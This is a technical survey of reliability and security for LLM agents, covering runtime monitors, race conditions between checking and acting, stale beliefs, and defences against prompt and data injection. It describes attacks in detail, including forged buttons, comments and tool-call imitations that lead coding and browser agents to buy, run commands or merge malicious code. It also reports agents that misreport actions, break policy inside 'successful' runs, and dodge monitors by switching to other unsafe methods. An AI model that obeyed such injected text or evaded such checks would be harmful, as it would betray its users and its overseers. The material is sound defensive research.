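Afoud and Wu's pilot study had a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters answer questions that required four linked facts. In ten runs, the agent without checks answered nothing, while the agent with checks but no separate planner answered eight correctly and declined the other two. The ten runs covered five questions twice, and the second pass repeated the first exactly, so the evidence amounts to only four correct answers out of five. The agent with checks also refused to repeat identical actions, and they acknowledge that this alone may explain why it finished.

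The conditions are more useful than these results, but the pilot also illustrates why the level of a check matters. One agent identified the wrong navigator at the second step of a question, and the next step built on that mistake. Every step passed its own check, just as each half of a double refund does. Only a check on the whole plan could reveal the fault, which was in how the steps fitted together.

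Binding checks can also leave most tasks unfinished. In a test described by Dantas and colleagues, the monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed less than 5% of their tasks correctly without doing anything unsafe, because they turned to other unsafe methods. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on one study. Still, it suggests writing rules about outcomes as well as tools. For example, an agent that may not issue a second refund might issue store credit for the same amount, and a cap on the total compensation for an order would catch both.

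### Checking the result after the run

A check after the run can't prevent harm, but it can cover everything the agent changed. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a benchmark of 507 business tasks that tests the final databases for wrong, missing and extra changes, and a run must pass every test. In one kind of task, the agent must enrol an employee in the remaining onboarding courses without enrolling them twice or closing the request too early.

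Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts on average, but it solved only 47.5% of the tasks on every one of its 20 attempts. Many failed runs ended normally after valid changes, so a list of successful tool calls would not reliably show whether the work was right. Li and colleagues could write down the correct final state because they had designed the tasks. A company rarely has a description of the correct final state, but it can still test the frame condition and the invariants.

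An agent can leave the environment in a perfect final state even though it made a refund for the wrong reason. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this a corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three agents on the retail and airline tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and had GPT-5 check the transcripts for six kinds of violation: breaking company policy, misstating the policy, misreporting data, claiming actions that did not happen, ignoring the user's wishes and leaving a question unanswered.

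| Agent | Retail: all successes | Retail: without violations | Airline: all successes | Airline: without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. These figures count wrong statements about the rules as well as forbidden actions. In the airline successes, actions that broke company policy made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the agent. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. But they didn't search the other successes for violations that GPT-5, the judge, had missed, and some of the runs GPT-5 judged were its own.

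A corrupt success leaves the environment in the right state, so Advani's count of false successes would include none of these runs. A company that checks only final states would find the false successes but miss the corrupt ones.

Running an action can also erase the evidence of whether its preconditions held. Once the order record shows "refunded", it may no longer show whether the kettle qualified for a refund. The monitor should therefore test preconditions before the refund, or at least save a copy of the order first.

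### Who writes the rules

People who know a business can write precise rules, but they may miss some cases. A language model can draft rules much faster. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. The rules caught 87% of the risky code in new test cases and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. But it also gives 95.56% as the share of risky tasks stopped, which would be recall, so one of the labels must be wrong.

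The mistakes in o1's rules are easy to recognise. A rule about deleting configuration files covered the files named in the examples but not similar ones. Another rule banned all pouring, so a robot could no longer water a plant. A speed limit for rain and fog applied only to the fast lane.

Estimates of how often models get rules wrong vary widely. In a manual review of Lean4Agent, Wang and colleagues found errors in only 36 of 1,460 conditions, or 2.5%. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models correctly translated between 24.8% and 34.2% of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. The tasks differ, but part of the gap may come from what each study counts. If each condition has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a set of twenty is entirely right only about 60% of the time:

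$$0.975^{20}\approx 0.60.$$

Software can also mine rules from past runs. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues developed around 2000, observes a program as it runs and lists the conditions that always held. Applied to a record of past refunds, this method might yield a real rule, that the total never changes. It might also yield a rule that no refund exceeds 100, merely because nobody has yet returned anything expensive. If employees regularly accepted late returns, the mined rules would allow them. A person should therefore review each rule before it takes effect.

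### How wrong and missing rules show

A rule that is too strict blocks correct actions, so it is soon noticed. The first version of JevAct's Python functions flagged 11.3% of correct airline changes. One fault was that they treated the error message "User not found" as a customer's record. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed a sample of the flagged changes and repaired the code, which cut the false alarm rate to 1.4%.

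JevAct also drops any question that flags more than 10% of the logged calls to a tool, on the assumption that real violations are rare. This removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. The assumption is risky because agents may break some rules often. Of the 260 airline changes that the researchers labelled, 101 were wrong. Before deleting a question that flags many calls, someone should look at a sample of them.

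A rule that is too lax or missing gives no such warning. All 36 faulty conditions in the Lean4Agent review were too weak. None of them affected whether a workflow passed in that study, but such errors are worrying because they would let bad work through without an alarm. Of JevAct's 101 wrong changes, 42 failed none of the questions. The questions cover company policy, and a change can comply with policy without being what the customer asked for. For instance, if a customer has two bookings that qualify for cancellation, the agent may cancel the wrong one.

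Planting faults is a good way to find missing rules. A developer can create the four faulty refunds in a test database, run the monitor and see which ones pass. Each refund that passes points to a missing rule or one that reads the wrong source. Running the monitor on past actions that people have confirmed as correct will expose rules that are too strict.

### When a correct action looks failed

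Many systems take time to record a change. Suppose the payment company charges the merchant at once but takes three days to credit the customer. Right after a correct refund, the customer still has 120 and the merchant has 4,955. The postcondition fails. The conservation rule, which missed all four faulty refunds, also raises a false alarm, because the total is 5,075 until the customer is credited.

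This is dangerous because an agent that thinks the refund has failed may issue it again. Three days later the customer would have 210. A monitor can prevent this by counting money in transit as a separate balance:

$$120+4{,}955+45=5{,}120.$$

The precondition for a new refund should cover pending refunds as well as completed ones. Giving each refund a fixed reference number also helps, provided the payment system ignores a second request with the same number.

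Shorter delays occur when a database keeps several copies of its records. A monitor that reads from a copy may get the old balance for a few seconds after the main record has changed. The monitor can read the main record instead, or wait briefly and read again.

Rules that allow longer delays need more verdicts than "pass" and "fail". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* uses four verdicts from runtime verification. A rule can be permanently satisfied, permanently broken, satisfied so far, or not yet satisfied. For example, the rule that a refund of 45 must reach the customer within three days is "not yet satisfied" on the first day. It becomes permanently satisfied if the money arrives in time and permanently broken if the deadline passes first. While the rule is not yet satisfied, the agent should tell the customer that the refund is pending.

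## Acting before the checked facts change

A monitor can read the right balance and still allow a bad payment if the balance changes before the money goes out. The time between reading a fact and acting on it is the check-to-use gap, which security researchers call "time of check to time of use". Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger described it in 1996 for programs that check a file and then open it. The gap is much longer for AI agents because the model generates its reasoning between reading and acting, which often takes several seconds and sometimes minutes.

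### Two payments from one balance

Suppose two agents pay bills from the same account.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Real balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads 500 and approves a payment of 400 | | 500 |
| 10:00:01 | | Reads 500 and approves a payment of 400 | 500 |
| 10:00:08 | Sends the payment | | 100 |
| 10:00:10 | | Sends the payment | −300 |

Both checks were correct when the agents made them, so a more capable model would have made the same mistake. The result is worse if each agent's software calculates 500 − 400 and saves the answer as the new balance. The record then shows 100 and looks normal, although 800 has gone out. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a similar test in which four agents wrote to one shared value at the same time and silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

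### Closing the gap

Reading the balance again just before paying only shortens the gap. If B rereads at 10:00:09, it sees 100 and stops. But if both agents reread at 10:00:07 and then pay, they overdraw the account as before. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, by making a change land between the last reading and the write. With rereading, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. The change made the action unsafe in five of the eleven test conditions, also 45.5%, so rereading prevented none of these errors. In practice, rereading would still catch changes that arrive before the last reading.

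A lock closes the gap by stopping other programs from changing a record until the holder releases it. If A locks the account before reading it and holds the lock until the payment is complete, B has to wait and then reads 100. This works only if every program that writes to the account respects the lock.

Locks also cause delays when agents hold them while thinking for a long time. If a lock still lets others read, A and B can both hold one and deadlock, each waiting for the other to let go before it can write. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of agents on ten workloads designed to cause conflicts. Holding locks throughout the task caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the pairs finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after the other. It is better to let the agent think without a lock. The software can then lock the account, read it, check it, pay and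 release the lock within a fraction of a second.

A conditional write closes the gap without a long lock. The service changes the record only if certain conditions hold at that moment:

```sql
UPDATE accounts
SET balance = balance - 400, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 7 AND version = 12 AND balance >= 400;
```

The version is a counter that goes up whenever the record changes. The database tests the conditions and makes the change as one atomic operation, so nothing else can alter the record between the test and the change. A's write matches version 12 and succeeds, leaving a balance of 100 and version 13. B's write no longer matches, so the database reports that it changed zero rows. B's software must treat this as a refusal and send no money. Zheng and colleagues list similar features in other systems, including the If-Match header for web services and condition expressions in Amazon's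 DynamoDB database.

A single "pay if there is enough money" tool also closes the gap, but only if the service that holds the balance does both the checking and the paying. If the tool reads the balance and then calls a separate payment service, the balance can still change between the two steps, even though the agent sees only one.

### Choosing the condition

The version and the balance conditions respond to different changes:

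| What happens before the payment of 400 | Version unchanged? | Balance at least 400? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone renames the account | No, so refuse | Yes, so allow |
| A deposit of 50 arrives | No, so refuse | Yes, so allow |
| Another payment takes 400 | No, so refuse | No, so refuse |
| Someone pays the same bill from another account | Yes, so allow | Yes, so allow |

A version check is safer when nobody can list everything the action depends on, but it blocks many harmless actions. In the PostgreSQL test, it blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after an unrelated change, while explicit conditions blocked none. Neither method allowed an unsafe write in the situations the conditions covered, but the explicit conditions missed all five hazards that Zheng and colleagues had left out of them. The last row of the table shows such a hazard, and the payment software would also need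 a condition that the bill is unpaid.

The software running the model should supply the version number it logged when the data was read, rather than have the model copy the number into its request. In the same test, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the model copied the number, and none did when the software supplied it. A model can copy the number incorrectly, and the check will still pass if the data has since reached the version the model wrote. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests.

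An action can also depend on records it doesn't change. For example, an edit to one program file may rely on a function in another. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called STORM, which therefore rejects an edit if any file the agent has read has since changed, and returns the new content. On a set of programming projects, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests with STORM and 63.8% when each agent worked in its own copy of the project. STORM also beat separate copies with the two other models tested, but a single agent did slightly better than STORM.

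Version checks get harder when the relevant facts are in different systems. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit. The refund is still allowed if the limit falls to £90, but not if it falls to £50. When a separate policy service stores the limit, the order's version number stays the same in both cases. The payment system must check the limit as it pays, or the policy service must reserve the £80 in advance.

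### When the service offers no conditional write

Many services don't let a caller attach conditions to an action. Some let the caller reserve what it needs instead, as when a hotel places a hold on a guest's card. The service checks the balance and sets the money aside in one operation, and the agent can complete the payment later.

Otherwise, a company can send all its agents' payments through one program that handles them one at a time and rereads the balance before each. This closes the gap between A and B, but only shortens it for direct debits and employees' card payments, because those don't go through the program.

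Actions that can be undone leave more room for error. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether software can reverse them, delay them or do neither. Its system lets an agent reserve a hotel room immediately because it can cancel the booking later. It holds back emails and transfers until all earlier work on the same records has finished. In a test, it sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. The system relies on developers classifying every tool correctly.

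If none of these is possible, the software should reread the checked facts as late as it can before acting, and allow only actions whose failure would do little harm. Lyu, Ren and colleagues recommend blocking an irreversible action when nothing links the check to the action.

### How common the gap is in ordinary tasks

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first dedicated study of the check-to-use gap in language-model agents. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging app Slack. Lilienthal and Hong examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each task and found that 56 tasks had a possible gap, where one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. Nobody attacked the agents, so the 56 are opportunities for error, not actual failures.

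They tested three defences with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage plans with a gap cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The requests were already specific, which left the agent few other ways to do the task.
- **Automatic detection** had GPT-4o label risky pairs of tools in advance, and software then looked for those pairs. It found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own. The labels came from tool descriptions alone, with no information about the user's request.
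- **Merging two tools into one** cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks, because the model no longer had to think between them.

All three together reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which is too small to be good evidence of an improvement. The 12% is also hard to explain, since 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may include only runs that the automatic detector flagged, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, most of the vulnerable runs went uncounted.

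Lilienthal and Hong describe the merged tools as atomic, but the measured 0.07 seconds shows that another program could still make a change between the calls. If changes arrive at random, on average once every $m$ seconds, the probability that at least one falls within a gap of $w$ seconds is

$$1-e^{-w/m}.$$

With one change a minute, the chance of a change during the gap is 2.8% for a gap of 1.70 seconds and 0.12% for a gap of 0.07 seconds. A company making 1,000 payments would go from about 28 conflicts to about one, and an atomic operation would bring the number to zero. Changes also don't always arrive at random, since two agents may start work in response to the same signal, and an attacker can keep trying. Merging the calls also prevents the model from looking at the first result before the second call runs, so any decision that depends on that result has to be written into the tool.

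### Web pages that change while the agent thinks

Evidence on the gap between checking and acting was still thin in July 2026, when *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) listed only two papers on it. One of them, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that use a web browser. It explains that a page keeps running scripts, timers and network requests while the model decides where to click, and that browsers give outside programs no general way to pause all of this. On the Forbes homepage, for instance, an advertisement can load over the spot where the agent is about to click.

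The DynWeb benchmark has nine artificial pages, and five additional cases use real sites such as Amazon and Yahoo Finance. The pages change in three ways: an element moves or is covered by another, a value changes, or something like a one-time password expires. In one case, the user wants a plane ticket if it costs at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is reasoning.

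All ten agents tested failed every case that involved a changed value or an expired code. Three of them could handle elements that moved, because they select a button by its identity in the page's code. The others click at a position on the screen, where something else may now be. Selecting the right button doesn't help if the price has changed.

The defence, called pre-execution validation, uses built-in browser features to record changes to the page's content and layout while the model is choosing its next action. Just before the click, software checks this record and, if it shows any change, cancels the click and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added the defence to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent made the error in every case without the defence and in none with it. Warning the agent in its prompt to watch for changes made no difference.

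The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds that model inference typically takes. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the check and the click. To see whether an attacker could exploit this gap, the researchers timed page changes to fall within it. They succeeded in two of 1,000 trials with a fixed delay and three of 1,000 with a random one. At these rates, an attack on a single click would probably fail, but a malicious page visited by thousands of agents would sometimes succeed.

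The defence achieved zero errors by cancelling clicks, and many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, so it may cancel safe clicks too. The published results include the errors prevented but not how many tasks the agent could still finish. The defence also can't detect a price that has changed on the seller's server but not yet on the page. To guard against that, the site would have to accept orders with a maximum price.

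When a target keeps moving, rerunning the model may not help. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) had a model click on a moving balloon. At 4 pixels per second, its original click always missed. Restarting the model with a new image also always failed, because the balloon kept moving while the model ran. Keeping the decision to click and updating only the position just before the click worked in all 100 trials. The update took about a millisecond.

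This pattern is useful for any value that changes quickly, but the new value must still satisfy the user's conditions. Software that replaced $500 with $700 without checking those conditions would buy the ticket the user didn't want. If the new value changes what the agent should do, the model has to decide again.

### Giving each belief a lifetime

An agent that works for days can't reread everything before every step. Its software can instead give each belief a lifetime and reread the fact when that time has passed. Letting the model decide when to reread works poorly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) compared models' decisions with people's judgments of when an assistant should call a tool again and when it could rely on an earlier result. Even with a timestamp on every message, none of the models tested scored above 65% for agreement with people,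 compared with 50% for guessing.

The formula for random changes also gives a lifetime. If a fact changes on average once every $m$ seconds and the acceptable risk of an outdated belief is $\varepsilon$, the lifetime is

$$L=-m\ln(1-\varepsilon)\approx \varepsilon m.$$

The table applies this to an agent that pays suppliers, with invented rates of change and a risk of 1%:

| Belief | Who else can change it | Average time between changes | Lifetime |
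|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an item | The supplier | 30 days | About 7 hours |
| Account balance | Other agents, staff, direct debits | 24 minutes | About 14 seconds |
| Contents of the agent's private draft | Nobody | Not applicable | Until the agent edits it |
| Supplier's bank account number | The supplier, perhaps an attacker | Several years | None, so check before each payment |

If a balance check is valid for only 14 seconds, it may expire before the model finishes generating its next action, so the agent also needs a conditional write, which succeeds only if the balance hasn't changed since the check. The account number almost never changes, but its average rate of change is not a reliable measure of risk when an attacker can choose when to change it. The agent should also accept less risk of acting on an outdated belief when the resulting mistake could be serious.

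*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested lifetimes on simulated company data. Software refreshed user accounts daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days. After 28 days, outdated data caused 4 wrong answers in 180 tasks, compared with 45 when nothing was refreshed. All four involved prices. The contract terms were much older but caused no errors, because they rarely changed. The test used one model and artificial data, but it supports setting lifetimes from measured rates of change instead of guessing which data matters most.

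The age of data must be measured from when it left its source, which may be earlier than when the agent read it. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) traced outdated answers from Anthropic's web-fetching tool to stored copies of pages. Rereading a page through such a tool can return the same old copy, which the agent may then wrongly treat as new.

When software can detect every change, it doesn't need to estimate a fact's lifetime. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes Concord, which links each tool result in the agent's context to the file it came from. If the file changes, Concord updates the result or removes it and tells the agent to read the file again. In 40 tasks where a file changed just after the agent read it, three recent models each answered between 15 and 24 correctly without help. A simple alert that the file had changed raised this to between 23 and 31,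 and Concord raised it to 40 for every model. All the changes in this test went through a tool that Concord monitored. If other programs could edit a file without Concord detecting it, the agent would still need to estimate a lifetime for what it had read.

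## Keeping attackers' data from passing as fact

An agent can form a false belief even from a page it has just read, because an attacker may have written part of the page. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix an error by applying the repair that a project's maintainer recommended on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone can comment there, so the agent can rule out strangers' advice only if it can tell which comments the maintainer wrote.

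### Two kinds of injection

An indirect prompt injection is an attack through text that an agent reads while it works, such as an email, a web page or a comment. The attacker can't change the user's request or the agent's software. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides these attacks into two kinds. In an instruction injection, the agent obeys the attacker's text. For example, it forwards confidential messages because an email contains an instruction to do so. In a data injection, the agent continues the user's task but accepts the attacker's text as a trusted fact. For example, it mistakes a stranger's comment for the project maintainer's and applies the stranger's supposed fix.

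Choi and colleagues write the model's input as instructions $I$ and data $D=(D_T,D_U)$. The trusted data $D_T$ is what the tool itself produced, such as the sender's address recorded by the mail service. The untrusted data $D_U$ is whatever outsiders can write, such as the subject and body of an email. In both kinds of attack, the attacker adds text $D_A$ to the untrusted data, which gives $D_U\|D_A$. The difference is in what the model takes the added text for:

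$$\text{Instruction injection:}\quad LLM(I,(D_T,\,D_U\|D_A))\approx LLM(I\|D_A,\,(D_T,D_U))$$

$$\text{Data injection:}\quad LLM(I,(D_T,\,D_U\|D_A))\approx LLM(I,\,(D_T\|D_A,\,D_U))$$

The symbol $\approx$ means that the two inputs lead to almost the same output. In the first case, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. In the second, it behaves as if the tool had produced that text. A defence that only separates instructions from data can't prevent the second case, because the attack works without the model mistaking the attacker's text for an instruction.

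### How a message can seem to contain another message

A mail tool returns each email as named fields separated by punctuation. A parser, a program that splits such text by fixed rules, always finds the right boundaries because the tool marks any of the same punctuation in the email's body as ordinary text.

A language model reads the whole result as one stretch of text and, without a parser's rules, judges from appearance where one email ends and another starts. If the body of an email contains text laid out like a second email, with its own sender, the parser still counts one email, but the model may count two and believe that the second came from the named sender.

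Choi and colleagues tested six models from late 2025 on simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. When the results were in JSON, a common format for structured data, the models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks. With GPT-5.2, imitations of JSON with punctuation that a parser would reject still worked 35.8% to 43.3% of the time. Imitating a complete entry worked much better than adding a few stray fields, which succeeded 11.8% to 20.0% of the time across the models. The models seem to respond more to the overall pattern than to particular characters.

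Results were worse on summaries of web pages, where the tools don't mark outsiders' text at all. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the attacker's answer in a third of those attacks, and GPT-5.2 gave it in all of them. Newer models may do better, but the problem comes from how models process text, so it would be risky to assume it has gone away.

The researchers also demonstrated three attacks on products that people use:

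- **A false button.** A user asked a web agent to summarise product reviews. One review contained an imitation of a "read more" button that carried the real purchase button's identifier, so the agent clicked "Buy Now". This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
- **A false author.** A stranger's comment on GitHub passed as the maintainer's, and the agent ran the stranger's command on the developer's computer.
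- **A false review.** A user asked an agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it was safe. The description of the change contained an imitation of a tool call and its result, showing harmless code. The agent concluded that it had already read the code and merged the real change, which was malicious.

The second and third attacks worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Choi and colleagues told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the problems before publishing, and the companies acknowledged them. The false review is the easiest of the three attacks to detect, because the execution trace has no record of the code being fetched.

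### What each defence protects

To compare defences, Choi and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, files, bank accounts, Slack messages and travel bookings. They ran 935 existing instruction injections and 108 new data injections against agents based on GPT-5.2. Instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any defence, and 0.2% of the time with none added. The results for data injections were very different:

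| Defence | What it protects | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The priority of instructions over data, through the model's training | 49.1% |
| Input filter | The model, from text that looks like a command | 50.0% |
| Output filter | The user's goal | 45.4% |
| Fixed plan | The sequence of steps | 40.7% |
| Random field names | The names of trusted fields | 28.7% |
| Two separate models | The choice of tools | 25.0% |
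| Permission policy | Whatever the rules restrict | 22.2% |
| Strict CaMeL | The use of any value from an untrusted source | 0% |

The first row includes one defence, because developers now train models to give the user's instructions priority over text from tools. This training seems to have helped a great deal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes an older benchmark on which instruction injection worked against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. But the 0.2% comes from published attacks that developers have had time to prepare for, so it doesn't mean the problem is solved. VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent in about 31% of tests before its safeguards engaged. The training also gives no protection against a forged sender, because real and forged senders both count as data.

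An input filter is a classifier that reads incoming text before the agent does. The one in this test, Llama Prompt Guard 2, detected 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. It looks for commands, and a forged sender's name isn't one. (The apparent rise from 49.1% to 50.0% is a single extra attack.)

LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck, an output filter, uses a model to compare each proposed action with the user's request. In a data injection, the two match because the developer asked for the maintainer's repair and the agent is trying to apply it. The filter allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. Only one of those referrals included the right reason, so a human reviewer would usually have been looking for the wrong problem.

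With a fixed plan, the agent decides on its steps before it reads any outside text, so an attacker can't add a step. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper on such designs, which deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. But if the plan is to find the maintainer's repair and run it, the agent still has to get the repair from outside text, and an attacker can use a data injection to supply a false one. To prevent this, the plan would have to specify the repair, which would require knowing it in advance.

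A permission policy restricts which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. Progent, the system in this test, stopped an attack whenever a rule covered the argument the attacker wanted to change. A rule that payments may go only to five listed suppliers would stop a payment to an attacker's account, but not a forged bill that sends money to the wrong supplier on the list. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that Progent checks an argument's value but not where the value came from.

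Random field names make forgery harder. The software adds a random code to the name of every field and tells the model to trust only fields with the right code. An attacker who wrote the email before the code was generated can't know it. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, resisted the false-button attack because it gives buttons random identifiers. On AgentDojo, this defence reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed only slightly, from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For instance, an agent adding up all the payments in an account's history included one that had never happened, even though the entry had the wrong code.

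Stripping special characters from outsiders' text would remove the characters an attacker needs for a forgery, but it also damages web addresses, file paths and other text that needs them. Choi and colleagues tested it only on the simple questions. The success rate of attacks on JSON results fell to 3.0% or less, but the models' accuracy on harmless questions also fell, from 81–85% to 68–72%. On web pages, up to 26.7% of attacks still worked.

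Syed and colleagues warn against directly comparing results for defences that act at different layers. The table avoids part of this problem because every defence faced the same attacks with the same model, but the difference between 28.7% and 22.2% is only seven attacks. Real attackers would also adapt to the defence they face. *The Attacker Moves Second*, discussed in Willison (2025), *Prompt injection*, describes adaptive attacks that broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

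### CaMeL on one payment

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the design with two separate models in 2023. A planning model sees the user's request and chooses the tools but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but can't call any tools. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that an attacker can still change the values the quarantined model returns. The planning model then uses a false address or account number in an otherwise correct plan.

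*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) presents CaMeL, which adds provenance labels to the two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest bill from a supplier. An attacker has sent an email whose body contains what looks like a second email, from the supplier, that gives the attacker's account number.

1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. Adapted from Willison's example, it might look like this:

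```python
emails = get_emails()
bill = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the supplier's latest bill in [emails]",
    output_schema=Bill
)
send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the emails and labels them as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails, mistakes the imitation for a real email and returns the attacker's account number.
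4. The interpreter stores the account number and the amount without showing them to the planning model. Both values came from the emails, so both keep the untrusted label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an address taken from an email stays untrusted.
5. Before it sends the money, the interpreter applies the policy for payments. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the user.

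Although the quarantined model gets the account number wrong in step 3, the money doesn't go out, and no part of this system has to recognise the forgery to prevent the payment.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, write a policy for payments as a formula:

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money}\Rightarrow\neg(\text{recipient tainted}\lor\text{amount tainted})\big).$$

"Tainted" means the value depends on an untrusted source, and $\mathbf{AG}$ means the rule must hold at every point of every possible run. Their extension of CaMeL tests the program against such rules before any tool runs. The program above would fail this test, and the planning model would receive a description of the fault so it could write another plan. A better plan would take the recipient's account number from the user's saved payees.

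That plan would still fail if the amount came from the email, even if the bill were real. A label records where a value came from, which is the same for a real bill and a forged one. This is the main reason CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. In its strict mode, the agent completed 36.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks (35 tasks), down from 86.5% (83 tasks). Strict mode also tracks indirect influence. If the plan is to pay today only when the email says the bill is urgent, the payment depends on the email even though the program copies nothing from it.

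CaMeL's normal mode, which ignores indirect influence, might be a better compromise, but the test couldn't settle this. Normal mode let through 23.1% of the data injections, which Choi and colleagues attributed to a bug. The interpreter dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted values, so in the example, the attacker's account number would have reached step 5 without a warning. The researchers reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. A corrected normal mode would be worth testing, because it might stop most of the attacks with fewer drawbacks than strict mode.

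Strict CaMeL's zero is strong evidence but also has limits. If the 108 attacks were a random sample of possible ones, a true success rate of up to 2.7% would still be consistent with the result:

$$1-0.05^{1/108}\approx 2.7\%.$$

CaMeL's protection comes more from its design than from this test, but the design protects only what the policies cover. Choi and colleagues had to extend the policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user. Someone has to write such policies for every tool and keep them up to date.

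### Tracking the origin of each argument

Later systems try to complete more tasks by applying different rules to different arguments of the same call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that a permitted tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from an untrusted source. But some arguments should come from one. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. Blocking any email influenced by the page would make the task impossible, while allowing all such emails would let the page redirect them.

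Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content. Each value carries a set of sources $O$ and a trust level $\tau$. When two values combine, the result keeps all the sources and the lower of the two trust levels:

$$O=O_1\cup O_2,\qquad \tau=\min(\tau_1,\tau_2).$$

Just before a call runs, PACT compares each argument's trust level with the minimum for its role. A recipient's account number needs a high level, while the message attached to a payment doesn't. A version without roles, which required every argument to come from the user, completed only 14.4% of the tasks in one test.

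On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against PACT with the three models that Fan and colleagues call the strongest, and PACT completed 38.1% to 46.4% of ordinary tasks. No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but it completed 28.9% to 30.9%. The security result is weaker than it looks because there were only 27 attacks, and two of the three models resisted 26 of them with no defence.

PACT also has to work out where each argument came from, and it got this right only 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools. It first looks for an exact match with earlier text, then applies some rules, and finally uses a language model. This is difficult because the agent's model may have rewritten the attacker's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* treats this as an open problem, because software with access only to the inputs and outputs of tools can't observe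 the model's reasoning. CaMeL avoids the problem by having an interpreter move the values, which is also why it needs a complete program in advance.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most promising recent results. Its system keeps a separate origin for every argument, memory entry and output field, and makes two checks immediately before each call. The first traces paths from untrusted sources to unsafe effects. The second compares the call's actual effects, such as who would receive a payment, with what the user's request authorised. In tests on eight benchmarks with agents from three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced task completion by at most three percentage points.

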